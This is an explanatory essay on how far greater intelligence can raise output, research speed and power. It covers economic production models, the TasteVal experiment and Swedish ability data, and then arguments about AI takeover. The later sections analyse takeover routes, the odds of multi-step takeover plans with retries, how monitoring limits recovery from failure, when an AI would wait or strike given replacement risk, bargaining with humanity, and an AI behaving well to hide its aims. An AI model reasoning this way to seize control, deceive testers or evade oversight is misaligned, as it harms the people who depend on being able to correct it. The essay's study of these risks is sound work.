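Amodei expects large gains in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes in general. Many successful projects also had little money.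 These are good signs that ideas were scarce, but they come only from successes and leave out any good ideas that failed for lack of equipment.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. Another comment suggests that human-like robots could make experiments at least ten times as fast as working through people. Robots would reduce the time experiments spend waiting for technicians, but not the time cells take to divide.

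### A production function with two inputs

Economists describe such limits with a *production function*, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs gives. A simple one takes the harmonic mean of equipment, *E*, and intelligence, *I*:

$$Y=\frac{2}{1/E+1/I}$$

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Raising intelligence tenfold gives 2/(1 + 0.1), or 1.82. Raising it a hundredfold gives 1.98, and no increase can take output past 2, because the equipment term in the denominator stays at 1. Similarly, if a job has two equally long stages, planning and building, faster planning can at most halve the total time.

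Equipment becomes more valuable as intelligence becomes plentiful. When intelligence is 100, doubling the equipment raises output from 1.98 to 3.92, while doubling the intelligence instead raises it only to 1.99.

The ceiling depends on how well one input can replace the other. A more general formula has a number, *ρ*, for this:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12E^{\rho}+\tfrac12I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When *ρ* is −1, this is the harmonic mean. As *ρ* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, √(*E* × *I*). When *ρ* is 1, it is the ordinary average, and a unit of intelligence can completely replace a unit of equipment. Equipment is 1 throughout the table.

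| Intelligence | Output if *ρ* = −1 | Output if *ρ* = 0 | Output if *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Economists call the inputs *complements* if *ρ* is negative and *substitutes* if it is positive. With complements, there is always a ceiling on what more intelligence can achieve, but it can be very high. The ceiling is 2 when *ρ* is −1, 4 when *ρ* is −0.5, and 1,024 when *ρ* is −0.1. So if we know that intelligence and equipment are complements, we still know little about how much we could gain from more intelligence unless we have also measured how strongly the two depend on each other.

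### Kording and Marinescu's saturation model

Kording and Marinescu's Brookings paper applies a formula of this kind to the whole economy. It divides work into an intelligence sector, which covers work that can be done remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything else. Surgery and classroom teaching take a lot of thought, but they count as physical because someone has to be there. Each sector uses workers and its own kind of capital, and AI replaces workers only in the intelligence sector.

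In this model, intelligence makes physical work less wasteful, and it adds nothing more once no waste is left.

In the main simulation, wages rise at first because AI makes the economy more productive, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout and eventually level off. If the intelligence and physical sectors are substitutes instead of complements, more AI can keep raising wages without limit once it has taken over all the intelligence work.

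The conclusion therefore depends heavily on *ρ*. Kording and Marinescu take their value from estimates of how well machines replace workers in manufacturing. Remote work and physical work are a different pair of inputs, so the value is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

They also cite historical evidence. Information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual economic growth, even in the 1990s and 2000s, when the price of computing was halving roughly every two years. Across many fields, progress per researcher has been falling by 8% to 10% a year. In 2024, American workers who used generative AI reported that it saved them only 5.4% of their time.

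All of this fits the saturation model but has other possible explanations. Progress per researcher might fall because the remaining problems are harder, and hiring more researchers is not the same as having more intelligent ones. In addition, the chatbots of 2024 could do far fewer tasks on their own than the AI agents of 2026.

### How much faster research could go

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones asks the same question about research. He models a research project as a large set of tasks, some for people and some for machines, and assumes that the lab divides its budget between them optimally. In his main examples, the rate of progress is a harmonic mean of the speeds of the tasks.

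Suppose a third of the budget goes on machines, which is roughly the share of US research spending that doesn't go on labor. If machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. In this version of the model, machine tasks also take a third of the project's time, so reducing that time to zero makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Shifting the machine budget to the remaining tasks makes progress another 1.5 times as fast, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

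Much of the spending on machines goes to microscopes, buildings and particle accelerators, which AI can't replace. If AI does half of the machine tasks, even infinite intelligence would make progress just 1.44 times as fast.

AI makes a much bigger difference if it also takes over tasks from people. The table shows how much faster progress could get if machines were infinitely good at everything they did.

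| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| All | No limit |

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. For progress to be ten times as fast, machines must take over about half of people's tasks, however intelligent the machines are. If they take over 80%, they need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines to reach that speed.

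Smaller gains would still matter. If productivity grew 1.44 times as fast, at about 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, then in 150 years people would be nearly 50 times as productive as today, rather than about 15 times.

The main evidence for the harmonic mean is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated *ρ* for hundreds of fields and found a typical value of about −1. But the differences it measured were between people on research teams, not between machines. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. Calculation was therefore not the only bottleneck, but the example is weaker evidence about an AI that could also choose the question, find the data and interpret the result.

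The benefit of greater intelligence should differ a lot between fields. Jones expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics enormously, because nearly all of its tasks are mental, and the proofs of 2026 fit that prediction. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments, so they may speed up only modestly.

### When intelligence can build the equipment

These ceilings assume that the amount of equipment stays the same. If intelligence is so plentiful that equipment alone limits output, output grows exactly as fast as equipment does. According to Kording and Marinescu, the amount of capital that American businesses use grew 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 69 years. If more intelligent engineers and managers could raise the rate to 20% a year, the same increase would take less than 13 years.

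The limit on what intelligence can achieve can be low this year and much higher in twenty years. It rises fastest if machines can build more machines, because each round of construction then speeds up the next. But construction also depends on things like mines, power stations and planning permission.

Robots could let AI do physical work itself, but their price has fallen slowly. An average industrial robot cost more than \$100,000 in 1995 and about \$20,000 in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. The price of getting AI to do a given task was halving about every six months. At that rate, it would fall fivefold in little more than a year, while robots took thirty years. Past robot prices are a weak guide to future ones, however, if AI starts to design the robots and the factories that make them.

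### TasteVal and the saving of experiments

Choosing experiments better can also reduce the equipment an agent needs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing power AI models and human experts need for experiments to reach the same result.

They created eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but never wrote the code. A second AI model, the same in every run, carried out the experiments on a single H100 chip. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on the chip and 120 hours in total. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt was used as the standard for that task.

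Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as these best attempts. That is like taking about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between tasks. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Greater intelligence replaced more than half of the computing time on these tasks, which would have been impossible if experts had already been using that time as well as anyone could. Extra thinking seemed to have a similar effect. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more, although with so few tasks the efficiency gain could be due to chance. The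 model often predicted an experiment's result and decided what would make it stop the experiment early.

An agent that could predict every result would not need to run any experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict results, by asking them for the scores of 1,173 experiments. They repeated some of the experiments many times to estimate the error that no predictor could avoid. The best models had closed about half of the gap between that minimum and the error from assuming that the next score will equal the last one. At the current rate of improvement, models would not close 90% of the gap until 2030.

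Final results have improved more slowly than efficiency. Models' results after the full 40 hours, relative to the experts', doubled only about every 15 months and showed no recent acceleration. None of the 540 final submissions that the researchers classified contained a newly invented method, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have required one.

The tasks also favored AI because each had a fast, reliable score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by about half, although this too could be chance. But an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost \$282 on average, compared with \$9,123 for an expert's, so the model might have done even better with an equal budget.

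TasteVal therefore shows that intelligence can replace some of the computing used for experiments in small AI projects. It doesn't show how far this can go, because every model could run experiments. It also provides little evidence about fields in which an experiment takes months and each result is hard to interpret.

### Authority and cooperation

Some of what a person needs besides intelligence comes from other people. A president's order moves an army because officers obey it, and most would obey the same order from a less intelligent president. An adviser with a better plan has to persuade the president first. This is why the powerful people in Patel's blog post don't have to be the most intelligent.

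Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects depend on its power, not its intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, thanks to accumulated knowledge and technology. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman also argue, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more earlier work, not because he was smarter.

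Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society can let AI systems become very capable and still limit their power. For example, a bank might let an AI system recommend loans but not transfer money. Whether this works depends on how easily a capable system could gain power that nobody meant to give it.

Intelligence can often help people win at least some of the cooperation they need. Suppose a project needs the approval of five officials who decide independently. If each has a 60% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is about 8%. If a better proposal raises each official's chance to 90%, the chance that all five agree rises to about 59%. A minister who could order the project to go ahead would not need a good proposal. If one official has to follow a rule that forbids the project, even the best proposal will fail unless somebody changes the rule.

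Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence helps much with persuasion. They point out how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. These examples are weak evidence about adults, who can follow an argument. Language models have also since changed many people's opinions in experiments.

### Intelligence among Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman also argue that intelligence helps less with long-term strategy than with shorter tasks. Elaborate plans are of little use when nobody can predict events years ahead, so an AI engineer should have a much larger advantage over people than an AI chief executive would. People could also use AI engineers and advisers, so an AI that wanted power would have to compete with people who had this help.

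The evidence comes from data collected by the Swedish army, which tested young men's cognitive ability on a nine-point scale with an average of about 5.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousands of kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
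| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower on intelligence tests. The company heads scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the population average, higher than about 80% of people. Barak and Edelman say that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

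Greater intelligence could still help leaders, despite these averages. Suppose leadership depends equally on twelve unrelated qualities, such as intelligence, energy and charm, and the people who reach the top are 3 standard deviations above average overall. They would average only about 0.87 standard deviations above the mean in each quality, close to the real figure for intelligence. But a given increase in intelligence would still help a leader as much as the same increase in any other quality.

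The table also contains some evidence in the other direction, since heads of larger companies scored higher than heads of smaller ones. It doesn't measure how well anyone did the job, so to find out whether intelligence improves leadership, researchers would have to compare how well more and less intelligent leaders run similar organizations.

### Ability among top earners

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, used the same kind of Swedish test to study pay. The 59,387 men took the test at 18 or 19, and the researchers followed their careers for 11 years around the age of 40, according to the study's own description, quoted in *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023). Men who earned more had generally scored higher, but above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at 1 standard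 deviation above the population average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

The researchers suspect that luck and family background matter more at the top, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023). Kording and Marinescu cite the finding as evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns.

*Steeper at the top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found a different pattern in Finland and Norway than in Sweden, using data on more than 350,000 men in each of the two countries. According to its abstract, which the economist Tyler Cowen posted under the title *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners scored 1 standard deviation higher than average earners, and the relationship between ability and earnings was steeper at the top. In an early draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö could not explain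 why Sweden looked different.

Even the Swedish plateau doesn't show that extra ability stops helping, because the study measured the average ability of people at each pay level rather than the average pay of people at each ability level. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are very able, and 10 of them reach the top pay band while 40 reach the one below. Of the other 900, 18 reach the top band and 72 the one below. Very able people then make up about 36% of both bands, so average ability is the same in each, even though a very able person is five times as likely as anyone else to reach the top band.

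Terviö also compared average earnings across test scores in Finland and found that they kept rising up to the highest scores. The pattern was even clearer for invention. About 7% of men with the highest score on one part of the test later filed patents, compared with less than 1% of those with below-average scores.

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), by Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris, combined four long-term studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Higher ability in youth was associated with better results in most areas of later life, including education, work and health. The researchers found no level above which extra ability stopped helping, and no sign that it did harm. But ability explained at most about a quarter of the differences between people in these outcomes, and almost none for some outcomes.

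Intelligence therefore seems to help throughout the range that these studies measured, but other causes also matter a great deal. In the 1920s, for example, the American psychologist Lewis Terman began to follow children with an IQ above 140. Many did well, but few were spectacularly successful, and two children who had scored too low to be included went on to win Nobel Prizes.

### Beyond the human range

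Studies of people can't show what would happen at levels of intelligence no person has. Suppose a person's success equals their intelligence plus twice the effect of everything else, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. Intelligence then explains only 20% of the variation in success. But an agent 10 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence, and average in everything else, would be more successful than all but about four people in a million.

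Suppose instead that intelligence stops helping at 2 standard deviations above average. The same agent would then be less successful than almost one person in five. The two assumptions lead to very different predictions about the agent but almost the same predictions about people, because only about 2% of people score above that level. The Swedish scale makes the assumptions even harder to tell apart, since it gives everyone near the top the same score. About 15% of the men scored 8 or 9.

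Test scores also show how people compare with one another, and a machine could differ from all people in ways the tests don't measure, such as speed or the ability to copy itself.

The studies could also overstate what intelligence alone would do for a machine. Everyone in them had a body, and nearly all could open a bank account, sign a contract and apply for a job. Less intelligent people have these advantages too, so the advantages hardly affect comparisons between people. But an AI system might have to obtain them before its intelligence was of much use.

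## What the limits imply for arguments about AI takeover

An AI without a body or a bank account could still be dangerous if it could work, steal or talk its way to whatever it lacked. The argument that an AI could take over the world has four premises:

1. Some AI will come to reason far better than people.
2. This advantage will carry over to the activities that decide a conflict, such as breaking into computers, inventing weapons and winning allies.
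3. It will outweigh people's lead in resources and authority.
4. At least one such AI will seek control over people.

The limits on intelligence mainly affect the claims about carrying over and outweighing. We can leave the last premise, which is about what an AI would want, until it is clearer whether an AI that wanted control could get it.

Arguments for AI takeover can easily skip the step between greater intelligence and power over people. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks people's stated opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, one of which goes straight from AI surpassing human intelligence to its being able to "model, predict, and exploit" people. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this step is the weakest. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Understanding AI, he takes superhuman AI seriously and agrees that its makers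 can't reliably give it the goals they want, but he doubts that it would become powerful enough to kill everyone.

### The skeptical case

Lee finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody, however clever, could predict the specific results of evolution, yet they guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee thinks living things, wars and elections are too complex to predict in detail, so even the best ideas need slow testing in the real world. In an earlier article, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, he gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light bulb filament. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, adds that an AI would need human hands for its experiments for a very long time, and that developing a really new piece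 of engineering takes more than 30 years.

People also start with almost everything a takeover would require. Physicists and codebreakers such as Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Lee points out that none of them gained much political power, because only governments could supply the factories and the radio intercepts. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an economic model, assumes that an AI begins with no power and has to take resources from weak people before it can challenge strong ones, which would give the strong some time to notice.

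Finally, people can use AI too. Someone who copies the moves of a chess program has an even chance against it. Lee therefore asks whether the best AI will be much smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI", and he expects rival companies to catch up with the first superhuman AI within months. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* and deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have its help. They propose controlling AI systems by monitoring them, limiting their access to what each job requires, and installing automatic shutoffs. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and an AI takeover might well start with military systems.

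Advice from the second-best AI helps only if it is honest and people act on it in time. People may also fail to act together. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that human control over a very capable AI would give a few people unparalleled power, and their rivals might prefer to help a different AI.

### Doing better than people

An AI can win without performing as well as possible. Suppose an AI and its human opponents each make 100 important decisions, and chance matters so much that the AI gets only 60% right and the people 50%. The AI still has about a 91% chance of getting more right than the people do. But if the people start with an advantage worth 15 correct decisions, the AI's chance of overtaking them is only about 22%. A small advantage in judgment can therefore decide a contest between sides with equal resources, but it may not make up for a large disadvantage in resources.

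On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI will have limits but see no reason why those limits should be close to human ability. Human intelligence has many limits too, yet people still far surpass chimpanzees. Heninger and Johnson looked for tasks that no intelligence could do well, but they also think there are undoubtedly many others that could be done much better than people do them. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction are real but don't restrict AI much in practice.

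The chimpanzee example shows that a huge gap can exist between two kinds of limited mind, but not that an equally large gap is possible between people and a more intelligent mind. People may also be able to ask a friendly AI for advice on dealing with a hostile one, whereas chimpanzees can't get such advice from humans.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that thinks a thousand times faster would not invent things a thousand times faster, because it would still have to wait for results. But they think intelligence can also shorten the wait. An AI might realize that old data already contain the answer, run many rough tests at once instead of one careful test, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. Bostrom made a similar point in a 2023 interview with Lee, saying that a smarter designer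 would choose structures that click together like Lego, so that small measurement errors wouldn't matter.

The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule after researchers improved their methods and equipment. That saved only 13% of the scheduled time, although researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years. The additional time an AI could save would vary by project, because only some experiments have fast substitutes.

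### Arguments that prove too much

Some arguments from limits would also rule out things that have already happened. One argument holds that no agent could gain control of the world, because plans require prediction and chaos makes long predictions impossible. The same reasoning would apply to people, and would show that they could never have come to dominate other animals. Yet they did, without being able to forecast the weather a month ahead or a pinball's path beyond a dozen bounces. Alexander Turner gives the same reply to arguments from complexity theory in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He writes that human beings are physically possible intelligences and that "they have come close to taking over the world."

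A critic could answer that people have already found nearly all the patterns any agent could use. But this extra claim is hard to defend, because the critic must then either deny that people should expect much more scientific progress or explain why they still should.

The human example shows that chaos does not make domination impossible, but it doesn't show that domination can be quick, because humans took many thousands of years to become dominant.

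An argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) partly avoids the problem. In the real world, possible outcomes multiply so fast that no computer could evaluate them all. Heylighen concludes that no AI could calculate a realistic measure of how well each outcome serves its goals, and that this undermines the claim that AIs with almost any goal would seek power. People can't evaluate every outcome either, but Heylighen thinks evolution has given them values that direct their attention to what matters. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before it can do harm.

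However, Heylighen also thinks that language models absorb human values from text and can use them to focus on what is relevant. If so, the number of possible outcomes would not stop a language model from planning a takeover any more than it stops a human dictator. That would leave his separate claim that language models have no drives of their own, which is about what an AI would want rather than what it could do.

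### Copies and speed

An AI could also gain an advantage without thinking better than people do. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with only human-level ability could defeat humanity by quickly growing to rival it in numbers and resources. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilization using only the internet.

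In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects the computers used to train a very capable AI could run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as ten million people. If people took a day to respond to an attack, an AI at 100 times human speed could do more than three months' worth of human planning for its next move in that time.

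Amodei thinks such a country would have a "fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He answers the objection that it has no bodies by saying it could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars or design new robots. It might not even need them, since people already carry out orders from others they have never met. He compares the danger to Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. But those countries had armies and territory from the start, and neither took over the world.

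Copies have weaknesses of their own. They run on chips that people own and can switch off, at least until the AI has secured its own supply. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computing power as Amodei expects, the same data center could run thousands of copies instead of millions. And a mistake in the original's reasoning will probably appear in every copy, so a million copies that agree may be no more reliable than one.

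### A plan with twenty steps

Whether long plans break down depends largely on what happens after a mistake. Suppose a takeover requires 20 steps, and the AI has a 90% chance of success at each. The chance that all of them succeed is

$$0.9^{20}\approx0.12$$

If the AI gets a second try at every step, and the two tries are independent, each step fails only 1% of the time, and the chance for the whole plan is

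$$0.99^{20}\approx0.82$$

The second tries help much more than a large improvement in skill would. If the AI halved its failure rate to 5% but had only one try at each step, its chance of success would be 36%.

The table shows how much the result depends on the second tries.

| Condition | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| One try at each step | 12% |
| A second, independent try at every step | 82% |
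| A second, independent try at only 15 of the steps | 51% |
| A second try at every step, but it works only half the time | 36% |
| Half of all failed first tries end the plan; the rest allow a second, independent try | 32% |

A second try may be less likely to work if the AI's first failure came from a misunderstanding it still has. Sometimes the AI gets no second try, because the first failure revealed what it was doing, used up something it can't replace, or took so long that the opportunity passed. An AI that guesses a password wrong can usually guess again, but if it asks an engineer to turn off an alarm and the engineer reports the request, it may lose access to the whole building.

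Monitoring therefore helps even when it can't prevent mistakes or attacks, because it makes failure harder for the AI to recover from. The AI might respond by looking for a shorter plan. With only five steps, its chance of success would be 59% without second tries.

### Threat models and the abilities they require

A limit that rules out one route to control may hardly affect another.

| Route to control | What the AI needs most | Main obstacles | Chances to try again |
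|---|---|---|---|
| A long chain of social effects | Detailed predictions about people | Chaos and people's reactions | Few, because the AI sees little of the chain |
| Breaking into computers | Technical skill and speed | Strong codes, isolated machines and alert defenders | Many, until someone notices |
| Inventing a weapon | Technical skill, materials and a laboratory | Slow experiments and suspicious suppliers | Some, but each takes time |
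| Gradual handover of authority | Usefulness to the people in charge | Laws, habits and distrust | Many, because failures look like ordinary errors |

The limits on prediction most weaken stories in which one well-chosen remark causes a catastrophe months later. AI Impacts argues that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original after about a second in any respect in which the brain is chaotic, which would limit an AI's ability to test the remark on a simulation of its listener. AI Impacts also suspects that the upper limit on manipulation is fairly low. It proposed checking this against the most effective human brainwashing but had not yet done so.

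Breaking into a computer requires little prediction of this kind, because the computer responds at once and the attacker can adjust. During tests in 2026, AI models from several companies broke into real organizations' computer systems. Keeping control of a system while its owners try to take it back is much harder than getting in, and the owners can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses.

Gradual handover requires the least from the AI. If people let AI take over a tenth of their remaining decisions every year, after 20 years they would make only 12% of the decisions they make now, though no single year would bring a dramatic change. *Keep the Future Human* warns that people may give up control of AI as well as lose it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that competition may shift influence towards whoever puts gaining power first, and that this could be catastrophic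 even if AI does what its owners want.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to slow the handover of control to AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. But this pressure weakens as AI gets more reliable. A company that has checked 10,000 of its AI's decisions and found one error will be tempted to stop checking, and that record is weak evidence of how the AI would behave if it had a chance to take control. A better reply for skeptics is that people can reverse many decisions to rely on AI, as long as they notice the problem while they still have the authority and skills to take over again.

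### Acting, waiting or bargaining

Limits on what an AI can achieve also affect whether it tries to take control, assuming it wants control. If it values success at 100, failure at 0 and its present situation at 30, it should try only if its chance of success is above 30%.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) concludes that nearly absolute power would tempt most agents that maximize expected utility, unless they already had very good prospects or seeking power had very large downsides. In a world with many competing powers, the general usefulness of power is a much weaker guide to what an AI will do. Chaos rules out absolute power in Tarsney's sense, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. But an AI could have nearly complete power over people without being able to control the weather.

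Tarsney also distinguishes agents that are "easy to please", because they find most outcomes nearly ideal, from those that are "hard to please". A low chance of success deters an AI from attempting a takeover only if it values its present situation enough. For example, an AI that values its present situation at 90 should not attempt a takeover with an 80% chance of success, but one that values it at 1 should attempt a takeover with a 2% chance.

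An AI whose abilities are growing may prefer to wait. Suppose it cares only about gaining control, and its chance of success is 20% now but will be 60% in a year. If there is a 50% chance that its developers will replace it before then, waiting gives it a 30% chance, so it should wait. If the chance of replacement is 80%, waiting gives it only 12%, so it should act now. Good oversight could therefore provoke an early attempt, but one that is less likely to succeed.

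The two sides might also make a deal. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of war to this case in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). Suppose an AI and humanity both want resources worth 100. The AI has a 40% chance of winning them all in a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI can then expect 30 from war and humanity 50, so both would prefer any deal that gives the AI between 30 and 50 to war.

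Goldstein expects such deals to be difficult. If the AI thinks its chance of winning is 70% while people think it is 40%, the AI will demand at least 60 and people at least 50, which is more than there is to share. Such disagreement is likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and it is uncertain how much intelligence can achieve. A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds but expect them to change. If the AI's chance will rise to 80% next year, it will then demand at least 70. People would get at most 30, so they may prefer to fight now, unless the AI can commit to asking for less.

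Goldstein's analysis covers AI about as powerful as humanity, since a far more powerful AI might have little reason to bargain with people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers a stronger AI with hostile goals and argues that it could still gain by leaving people more than they need to survive, because then it wouldn't have to look elsewhere for resources. That would protect people only as long as they provided something the AI couldn't get more easily without them.

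### Risk when success is unlikely

Even if each takeover attempt would probably fail, the total risk could be high. If there are 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. But people would probably learn from early failures. If each failure halved the next attempt's chance of success, the total risk would be only about 2%, so the total risk depends heavily on how people respond to failed attempts.

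An AI may also attempt a hopeless takeover because it has misjudged its chances. If it picks the plan that looks best out of thousands, the optimizer's curse will make that plan look better than it is, unless the AI corrects for this. A failed attempt could still kill many people, for example by shutting down power stations.

People would not get a second try after a successful takeover. In the comments on *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, one writer compares AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However much its keepers learn while it is small, they can't safely test what it will do once it is strong enough to burn the city down. Another commenter replies that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too, so a change of circumstances alone doesn't show that earlier tests will mislead. The same commenter had estimated that a few years with AIs of roughly human ability, before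 far more capable ones arrived, would make a takeover about a third as likely.

That commenter is mainly worried about an AI that works against the people who test it. An AI that wants control has a reason to behave well while it expects an attempt to take control to fail, so the limits that deter it can also prevent people from discovering what it wants.
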